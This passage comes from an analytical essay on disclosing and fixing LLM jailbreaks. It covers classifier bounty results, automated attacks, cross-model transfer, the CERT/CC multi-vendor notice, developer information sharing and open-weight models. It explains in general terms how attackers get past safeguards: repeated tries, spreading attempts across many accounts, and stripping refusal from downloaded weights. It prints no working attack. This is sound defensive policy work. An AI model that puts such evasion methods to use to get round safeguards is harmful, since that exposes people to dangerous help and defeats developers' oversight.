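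The experiment is less reassuring about determined attackers. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so nobody searched the retrained classifier for remaining gaps. Peng and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew how the defence responded might design attacks to evade it. They also tested chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which were much less capable than those of 2026. And they assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is easy when Hana reports one but much harder when an attacker keeps it secret.

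### The January 2026 tests

Testers looked for gaps in the classifiers that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They called it a universal jailbreak if it did this for all eight.

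The oldest of the four systems tested checked requests and answers separately. The second checked each answer together with its request, which made disguised answers easier to spot. The third saved money by using a small classifier to select which conversations the larger one should examine. In the fourth, a probe on the model's activations did this first check and passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier.

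| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Work on the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. A trial on real traffic in December 2025 flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, while the original classifiers had refused 0.38 per cent, so stronger protection doesn't always mean more false alarms.

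Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't show that the final system was safer than the previous one. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would produce fewer than two vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The table may therefore show no universal jailbreak partly because of who did the testing.

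The low rate of false alarms may not hold for hacking either. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for details of a nerve agent, but programmers look for security flaws every day. In describing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic calls cybersecurity particularly challenging for this reason.

### Automated attacks

The human testing in January soon became an outdated guide to what attackers could do. AISI developed an automated method a month later, and by June had used it to jailbreak both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 within hours. If testers can find a new jailbreak that quickly, a developer that takes three weeks to block each one can't keep up.

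However, testers may have advantages that attackers lack. In an earlier search for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, access to the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and the option of switching off some protections and enforcement. An outsider would not have this help and could lose an account. The times are therefore better evidence that skilled people can find a jailbreak than of how long a criminal would need.

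Automated attacks have also become less successful against newer safeguards. SC Media reports that before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran automated attacks over 400-turn conversations and let the attacker go back and retry whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time on Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent on Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. 0DIN found that 130 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short.

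Developers have become much better at blocking old techniques, but experts with automated tools can still find new ones. A deadline can be set for blocking a reported technique, but it is much harder to set one for removing every weakness of the same type.

### What 99 per cent means after many tries

An attacker can get past a fix that blocks 99 per cent of attempts by trying repeatedly. If each try has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

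| Share of tries blocked | Chance of success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose the 1 per cent that gets through consists of a few harmless requests that the classifier always misses. An attacker who wants something else could then fail a thousand times, and the table would greatly overstate the chance of success. The table would understate it if the attacker, or the attacker's software, learned from each failure. An attacker can also reuse and share wording that works, so one success can be worth many.

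The same problem affects estimates of how well several safeguards work together. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* calculates that five layers, each blocking 90 per cent of attacks, would let through only 0.001 per cent if they failed independently. But a request disguised well enough to get past one classifier is more likely than usual to get past another. If each layer after the first stopped only half of the attacks that reached it, about 0.6 per cent would get through, more than 600 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers tended to give similar results on jailbreak attempts, and that the probe's results were less similar to theirs. Adding the probe therefore improved protection more than adding another ordinary classifier.

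Account monitoring helps by limiting the number of tries. If Alder suspends an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 5 per cent chance of success, and needs 20 accounts to get back to 63 per cent. Opening that many may be easy if accounts are free and can use invented names, but it would be expensive and risky if each needed a verified identity. In a milder version of the same idea, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

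Monitoring is weaker against attacks that finish before anyone reviews the records or that are spread across many accounts. Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5's use for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Keeping such records can help Alder find accounts that used Hana's technique before she reported it, but it also means storing more of customers' conversations. A strict limit of five blocked attempts would sometimes suspend a toxicologist who had done nothing wrong.

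### The cost of false alarms

Even a small increase in false alarms affects many people on a popular service. If a fix wrongly blocks another 0.1 per cent of requests, a chatbot that receives 10 million requests will block 10,000 more harmless ones. The January classifier, which flags 0.05 per cent of requests, would flag 5,000 of the 10 million, so this fix would triple the total to 15,000.

Whether the fix is worth blocking harmless requests depends on how many attacks it stops and how bad they would be. Suppose 100 of the 10 million requests use the jailbreak. A fix that blocks 99 per cent of them stops 99 attacks but also blocks 10,000 harmless requests, about 100 for each attack stopped. Most people would accept this to keep someone from building a chemical weapon. It would not be worthwhile for the Amazon jailbreak if weaker models give the same help, as Anthropic's tests suggest.

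A fixed deadline can lead developers to make bad trade-offs of this kind, because the easiest way to block a jailbreak by day 45 is to block everything that resembles it. Ten such fixes could block 100,000 harmless requests if they affected different users. Software vendors also release hurried patches that break things, as some did after Meltdown, but their customers usually notice when a computer won't start, while a user whose request is refused may never learn that a recent fix caused it. Developers should therefore report the increase in false alarms together with the share of attacks blocked, which Anthropic did not do for Fable 5.

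### Which jailbreaks suit a deadline

A fixed deadline suits a jailbreak of a hosted model when the technique has a recognisable form and an attacker would need to use it for some time to do much damage. The second condition comes from Peng and colleagues, who apply it to rapid fixes in general. If each answer does little harm by itself, the developer has time to notice the abuse and block it. The Amazon jailbreak fits this description, since an attacker who used it to find flaws would still have had to turn them into working attacks. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline looks reasonable for such cases, given that Anthropic needed at most three weeks.

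Hana's jailbreak needs a faster response, because one accurate answer about poisons could be enough to kill someone. Alder should restrict the subject within days of confirming her report and use the rest of the embargo to train a narrower classifier. Anthropic has promised something similar for the most severe jailbreaks of its own models. It says it will begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

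The parties also have to agree beforehand on what Alder must achieve by the deadline. A test that used only Hana's exact wording would be too easy to pass. The clearinghouse could write its own variants, withhold some from Alder, and try each many times on the corrected chatbot. It could then publish the share that Alder blocked and the increase in false alarms. If Alder missed the target, Hana could still publish her general account while the prompt stayed secret.

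Deadlines work badly for jailbreaks that rely on a capability the model needs for ordinary work. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch. Blocking one of these quickly might mean withdrawing the capability from everyone. Deadlines also do little about automated methods that can produce a new jailbreak soon after the developer blocks the last one, or about open-weight models, whose developers cannot update copies people have already downloaded. For a hosted model, the developer could respond to the first two problems by restricting the most dangerous uses immediately and letting outside testers repeat their attacks every few months. Publishing the results would put pressure on the developer without setting a deadline for a complete fix.

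## When one jailbreak works on many models

Hana's poison jailbreak works on both Alder's and Birch's chatbots, although the two companies share no code. When a software flaw affects several vendors, investigators can usually trace it to something their products share, such as a library that every vendor copied. The features that language models share are harder to see, and nobody can tell in advance how many models a new jailbreak will affect.

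### Why models share weaknesses

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar examples to teach them to refuse. Suppose two companies each build a mathematics tutor and teach it to refuse using examples of pupils who bluntly ask for the answer. If a pupil words the request in an unusual way that neither set of examples includes, it may get the answer from both tutors.

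Separately trained models may also represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether this similarity helps jailbreaks transfer between models. They ran 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models from three families, combining each of 33 known jailbreak strategies with each of 313 harmful requests. They then used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models were. For each harmless prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to it, and measured how much the two models' lists overlapped.

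Strong jailbreaks for one model tended to work on models that resembled it, and transfer was never weak between very similar models. Similar models often have similar training data too, so the correlation doesn't show which matters. To test this, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, this raised the overlap between the models from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator succeeded more often on the model it imitated after this training. The training didn't include the other model's responses to harmful requests, so the shared weakness probably comes partly from how models represent ordinary text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that the internal pattern behind refusals also carries over between models with different architectures.

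Training two models on the same data seems to make their weaknesses to jailbreaks only slightly more alike. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models built from 25 sets of training data. An earlier project, DataDecide, had trained three models from scratch on each set. Chang and colleagues made two versions of each model, with the same refusal training in a different order, and measured how often each version failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two versions of the same original model had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained separately on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data.

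Even among the least related models, which were trained on different data, a prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model had a 58.7 per cent chance of working as reliably on another. The models' common refusal training may explain some of this, and they were far smaller than leading chatbots. Still, the results suggest that a clearinghouse can't use what it knows about Birch's training data to tell whether Birch's chatbot is affected, so somebody has to try the jailbreak on it.

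### How often attacks transfer

The largest measurements concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates include attacks that contestants had developed on the same model.

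The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with 22 models, reports a similar pattern and adds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. A finder who gets past a well-protected model should therefore suspect that many others are affected, more so than one who gets past a weak model. However, the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another.

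Other tests found less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) reports 2,809 attacks replayed on 14 models acting as payment agents. At the main test levels, only 83 of the attacks caused an unauthorised payment on any model. Of those, 43 worked on only one model and none worked on more than five. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found little transfer even between successive versions of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Attacks developed on one generation produced harmful answers 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time on the others, compared with 12.3 to 33.7 per cent on the original.

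The Gemma results also help explain why estimates vary so much. The replayed attacks got past a refusal up to 52 per cent of the time on one generation, far more often than they produced harmful content. Chang and colleagues count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so their method will find more transfer than one that checks whether the answer is harmful. The stricter count is more useful for disclosure. If Birch's chatbot answers Hana's question with vague or wrong chemistry, Birch's safeguard is weaker than it thought, but the answer gives a poisoner little help.

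### Whether classifiers have reduced transfer

Classifiers should make transfer harder, because an attack has to get past each company's classifiers as well as its model. *JailBound* (2026) found that attacks developed on an open-weight model transferred least to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but it did not establish why. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared individual safeguards on one system. A guard model, a kind of classifier, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 74 to 3 per cent, while five of the six other safeguards made little difference.

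Jailbreaks can still transfer despite classifiers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that stopped every standard attack they tried on a set of dangerous requests, but an attack developed without access to those classifiers succeeded 33 per cent of the time. Even so, classifiers have probably made it harder to copy a jailbreak from one company's chatbot to another's. To measure the effect directly, a tester would have to replay the same jailbreaks on several companies' models with the classifiers on and off. Outsiders can't switch them off, so developers would have to cooperate with a body such as AISI.

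### The CERT/CC notice of April 2025

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled two jailbreaks, one reported by David Kuszmar and the other by Jacob Liddle, that each worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, lists eight services affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's affected all of them except Meta AI. Either could get a chatbot to give instructions on subjects such as drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach increased the risk.

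It published the notice on 25 April 2025 and revised it four days later. The vendor records in the notice show when CERT/CC told each company:

| Company | Told on | Days before publication | Company's statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
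| Microsoft, for Copilot | No record | Unknown | None |

Five companies got slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, while X got less than three weeks. Microsoft may have heard some other way, but the notice doesn't show it.

DeepSeek's reply shows how the dispute over definitions affects a real case. The company said that its model had made up the "internal parameters" in the report and that they were not leaked secrets. It therefore classed the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving its model's protection. The notice lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, though its main text includes DeepSeek among the affected services.

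According to the notice, affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It doesn't name those companies, and the only statement it includes is DeepSeek's. Someone choosing a chatbot that April could not have learned from the notice which services were still exposed. The CERT Coordination Center's data record for the notice lists no CVE number for the jailbreaks, so other databases had no standard identifier for tracking them.

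An earlier case involving a single company had a clearer outcome. Kuszmar found another jailbreak in ChatGPT, and CERT/CC told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC's Christopher Cullen, who also wrote the notice about the eight services, reported in the notice for this case that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and he included a statement thanking the finder. Two cases prove little, but the difference between them is what one would expect from Manion's experience with software.

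The April notice also described both techniques in a few sentences. A software advisory can usually describe a flaw without giving readers a working attack. But a jailbreak may be little more than an idea in ordinary language, which anyone who understands it can try at once. CERT/CC could have published the affected services, the dates and the replies on day 50, and held back the description until each company had confirmed a fix or an independent tester had checked for one.

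### Why one fix does not serve everyone

When Log4Shell became known in 2021, the foundation that maintained the affected logging tool could write one fix for everybody who used it, though thousands of organisations still had to install it. Alder, by contrast, trains its classifier for its own model and rules about what to refuse. Birch can learn from Alder's examples, but it has to train its own classifier and check how many harmless questions that classifier blocks.

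It is also harder to find out who is affected. Developers can't search a model for a jailbreak the way a software company can search its products for a faulty library. Hana would have to test every chatbot, in several versions and with several wordings. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that a chatbot was safe, since a small change might make the technique work. The companies she tells may not help, because recipients of flaw reports do not pass them on by default, as Longpre and colleagues note.

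The comparison with a software library works better for products built on a single hosted model. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that the universal jailbreak AISI found in GPT-5.5 affected every customer that used the model through OpenAI's programming interface. A homework app and a law firm's research tool might both be exposed without their developers knowing. But OpenAI can protect both at once by improving the safeguards on its own computers.

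Unlike ordinary software, a hosted model can also be fixed without giving attackers a patch to study. During the Meltdown embargo, outsiders found clues in the public patches for Linux. If Alder installs a new classifier, attackers see only that some requests no longer work. They might guess what changed, but they can't read the fix to learn the technique. Developers therefore don't need to release their fixes on the same day, and Alder has no reason to leave its users exposed while Cedar finishes.

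### The chance of a leak

Each additional company that learns of a jailbreak raises the chance of a leak. Suppose a clearinghouse tells ten developers, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking the jailbreak during a 90-day embargo. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.97^10, or about 74 per cent, so there is about a 26 per cent chance that the embargo is broken.

| Developers told | 1% chance of a leak at each | 3% at each | 10% at each |
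|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 88% |

The 3 per cent figure is an assumption. CERT/CC saw only a few leaks in thirty years of software cases, which suggests a lower one, but nobody has a comparable record for jailbreaks. Leaks may also not be independent. If a thief breaks into the clearinghouse, for example, the number of developers the clearinghouse has told makes no difference.

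Halving the embargo reduces the risk of a leak as much as halving the list of recipients. If the risk is the same every day, telling ten developers for 45 days carries a 14 per cent chance of a leak, the same as telling five developers for 90 days. The shorter embargo is usually better, because the shorter list leaves five companies' users unprotected. With a 90-day embargo, adding a tenth developer raises the chance of a leak by about two percentage points, from 24 to 26 per cent. That increase is worth accepting if the tenth company has millions of users and the jailbreak works on its chatbot, but not if nobody has checked that it does. The clearinghouse should therefore test the jailbreak on each company's model before notifying the company. If most jailbreaks affect only a few models, as the results for payment agents suggest, many lists will be short.

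### Warnings between developers

Developers have sometimes warned one another about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. In two cases in 2024, the company that described the jailbreak chose whom to tell and when. Anthropic briefed other AI companies in April before it published research on one such jailbreak. When Microsoft described another in June, it said it had already shared its findings with other AI providers.

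The Frontier Model Forum has tried to make such warnings routine. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats (such as the methods of particular attackers), and dangerous capabilities. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, adds that the forum had earlier helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published, but doesn't specify whether they were notified before publication.

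The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that a recipient may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. This should reassure a company that its rivals won't use the information to build better products. Members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

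Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The forum reports "concrete" improvements in members' safety and security, but not how many jailbreaks they shared or how quickly. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public, so readers can't see how the forum would enforce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any jailbreak.

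The forum's membership is a bigger limitation. Kuszmar's jailbreak affected services from eight companies. Five of them belong to the forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral AI and the maker of Grok do not. The forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Until it does, a warning to every member can still miss the companies most likely to need it.

Contracts and laws can also make it harder to warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the non-disclosure agreements for existing bounty programmes do not clearly allow a finder to tell a second developer. If Hana reports to Alder under such an agreement, she may have to ask Alder's permission before warning Birch. Competition law can make rivals cautious about exchanging information, and export law may limit what they tell foreigners. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the forum's director,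 Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clear guidance on both laws. He testified on 4 June, eight days before the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

A standing government review could make companies even more cautious. The forum warns that companies will share less if joining a private exchange triggers a duty to report to regulators. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to report any serious jailbreak they find, whether or not they also tell their rivals.

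### Open-weight models

Suppose Hana's technique also works on Dogwood, an open-weight model that people have downloaded 100,000 times. Its developer can train a version that resists the technique, but can't replace the copies on other people's computers. Some owners won't update, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version because the technique still works on it.

An attacker with a copy of Dogwood doesn't need Hana's jailbreak. Anyone who can alter a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing and can run it without any separate classifier. Angell and colleagues cite research that traced refusal in several open-weight models to a single pattern in their activations, which someone with the parameters can remove. Meserole describes a related problem, in which a model trained on a stronger model's outputs can acquire its abilities without its safeguards. Once somebody releases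 such a model openly, attackers can use those abilities freely.

An embargo on a jailbreak for Dogwood therefore has no clear end point. Alder's embargo can end once its new classifier works, but no similar fix can reach the Dogwood copies already in circulation. Keeping the prompt secret also does little to stop a capable attacker, who can retrain the model instead. It may still slow down a beginner who doesn't know how to do that.

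Disclosure can still help people who run Dogwood for legitimate purposes. A cloud company that offers the model to customers, or a school that uses it for a mathematics tutor, can put a classifier in front of it. Dogwood's developer can use Hana's report to improve the next release. If the model gives dangerous help that nobody can withdraw, the people likely to be attacked need a warning more than the developer does. A fixed embargo of a few weeks would be enough for the main hosting companies to act, and Hana could then publish a general account.

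The main reason to keep her prompt secret for longer is that it may also work on hosted models. Dziemian and colleagues checked for this before publishing. They released 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model that had not worked on any closed model they tested. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave AISI and CAISI the full collection. Other finders could copy this arrangement, but they should also give each developer any attacks on rivals' models that worked on its own when replayed. Otherwise, a company could remain unaware of a weakness that two governments know about.

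### Whether to tell foreign developers

CERT/CC told DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral AI, a French one, on the same day that it told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is normal practice for software vulnerabilities. It has a clear benefit because DeepSeek and Mistral have users around the world, including in the United States, and an attacker whose jailbreak is blocked on Alder's chatbot could switch to a foreign chatbot if nobody had warned its developer.

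A foreign developer or its government could use the report before other companies have fixed their models. China's 48-hour reporting rule applies to flaws in network products, and it is unclear whether it covers jailbreaks, but a Chinese company might pass the report to the state even if the law doesn't require it. If the technique also works on Alder's most capable model, the state would learn how to get help that Alder gives only to customers it has vetted. Foreign developers have a similar reason to worry about their own reports, because an American company could pass them to an American intelligence agency.

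A short delay would remove most of this risk. Because Alder can fix its hosted model without revealing the technique, the clearinghouse could give Alder a week or two to block the jailbreak before telling developers that might pass it on. It should base the delay on how dangerous the jailbreak is and whether a company has kept earlier embargoes, not on nationality alone. For a jailbreak like the two in the April notice, which CERT/CC considered low severity, telling everyone on the same day is simpler and fairer. For one that helps with a chemical weapon, Alder should hear first, but the foreign developer still needs the report soon afterwards because its chatbot could give the same instructions.

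## What bug bounties for jailbreaks have found

Software companies encourage people to report vulnerabilities by paying them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tried the same with jailbreaks. These bug bounties also test a developer's safeguards. If a developer offers thousands of dollars for a jailbreak and receives none, that is some evidence that its safeguards are hard to bypass, though how strong the evidence is depends on the bounty's rules.

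### What bounties achieve for software

In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied about three years of bounty payments for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28 per cent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Each programme paid about $190,000 a year in rewards, which the researchers thought compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security staff. In 2020 Thomas Walshe and Andrew Simpson found that an average programme cost less per year than two extra software engineers. Piao and colleagues conclude from such research that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than companies spend on finding flaws themselves.

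In a 2017 study of 35 HackerOne programmes, however, Thomas Maillart and colleagues found that finders can expect to earn less from each further flaw in the same programme, so they move on to newly launched ones. A bounty can therefore receive few reports because its best participants have left, even though many flaws remain.

Duplicate reports also discourage finders. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. These rules stop friends from sharing a flaw and each collecting the reward, but a finder may work for a week and earn nothing because somebody else reported the flaw a day earlier. Duplicates are harder to define for jailbreaks because nobody can trace two prompts to the same faulty line of code.

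### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic began with an invitation-only bug bounty programme for its released models. In 2024 it let outsiders apply to test safeguards it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers, and 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions and had to find one technique that produced detailed answers to all of them. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded.

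The bounty had shown that strict classifiers could withstand a long attack, but Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The company then built a more practical version and invited the public to break it.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anyone could enter the public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

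The safeguards held for the first five days. In the last two days of the challenge, four entrants (one of them a team) got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot. It counted only people who got past at least the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than four in 339. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each successful entrant needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After getting past seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

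The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

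The answers were also less useful than a pass suggests. On seven of the eight questions, they contained less of the expected detail on average than answers from a model without safeguards. This is partly because participants moved to the next question as soon as they passed, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have got by continuing.

### The chemical and biological programme

By May 2025 Anthropic had started another bounty to test the classifiers it was preparing for its stronger models. It covered universal jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic advertised rewards of up to $25,000, while its safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, depending on the quality and breadth of the jailbreak. A skilled finder who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour.

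Anthropic reported that the bounty and its other tests had uncovered several ways to extract information that the classifiers should have blocked. The answers were usually, but not always, much worse than those of an unprotected model, and Anthropic said it had found a fix for each method. It did not separate the bounty's discoveries from those of its own staff and contractors, or say how much it had paid. The January 2026 results came from later bounty testing.

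Anthropic always expected some universal jailbreaks and was counting on finding and blocking them quickly. In May 2025, it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most 10–20% of days.

Attempts from a bounty can help a developer block later attacks, even when nobody wins the main prize. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty into earlier and later halves. It then used Peng and colleagues' method to train a classifier on imitations of the earlier prompts. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. The classifier also blocked more harmless biology questions, and its false alarm rate on one difficult set rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. A developer that published only "no universal jailbreak found" would have left out the prompts, which were the most useful product of its bounty.

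Bounty hunters also tested Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards. Participants must get answers to a fixed set of dangerous questions with a single prompt, starting from a new chat.

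| Model | Testing period | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, with no end date | Not announced | $50,000 |

In the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. For GPT-5.5, it accepted only attacks made through the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. A good result there would be weaker evidence about the ordinary ChatGPT app, which may have different safeguards.

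In July 2026 OpenAI turned the series into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). It does not seem to have published the results of any round, including how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. The larger reward is not evidence of the outcome either way, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded, because somebody had and it wanted to find more jailbreaks, or because too few experts had applied.

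OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the same day, says much more about other kinds of testing. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one worked on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private firms spent more than a month testing, and OpenAI says that it dealt with all their findings before the launch. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, and expected further testing to find similar ones.

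AISI's results are not directly comparable with the bounties. AISI was attacking cyber safeguards, while OpenAI's bounties concern biology. AISI also had inside information about the safeguards, as in its earlier work for OpenAI. A bounty hunter with an ordinary account is in a position closer to a criminal's, so a bounty can show more realistically what an outsider could do. That would be a good reason for OpenAI to publish its bounty results.

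### What a bounty with no winner shows

Suppose testers find one universal jailbreak for every 1,000 hours of work on average, and each hour is equally likely to produce one. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. In 3,000 hours it falls to e^(−3), or 5 per cent. The table gives the chances for other averages, including the 3,700 hours that produced one universal jailbreak in the public challenge.

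| Average hours needed per universal jailbreak | Chance of finding none in 1,000 hours | In 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 3,700 | 76% | 44% |

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent over 3,000 hours without a winner. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks of the prototype took those participants more than 1,000 hours on average, but poor evidence that the prototype was stronger than the system the public broke. The 1,000 hours reported for Fable 5 are even weaker evidence, because testers would often find nothing in that time even if a universal jailbreak existed.

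The same total hours of work can also produce different results depending on how they are divided among participants. If a skilled participant needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, 20 such people could plausibly find several in a total of 1,000 hours, while 500 people who each try for two hours will probably find none. Anthropic's total for the first bounty averages about 16 hours per active participant, half the time the fastest successful entrant in the public challenge needed. Developers should publish both the total hours and how they were distributed.

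Who can take part matters for the same reason. The invited programmes choose people with relevant experience, which should raise the quality of the attacks, but they lose experts who won't sign a non-disclosure agreement or who, like Pliny, want the data to be public. The public challenge was open to anyone, and participants found a universal jailbreak within a week. That challenge tested a different system, so open admission may not explain the result, but a developer that tests only with approved applicants can't know what others would have found.

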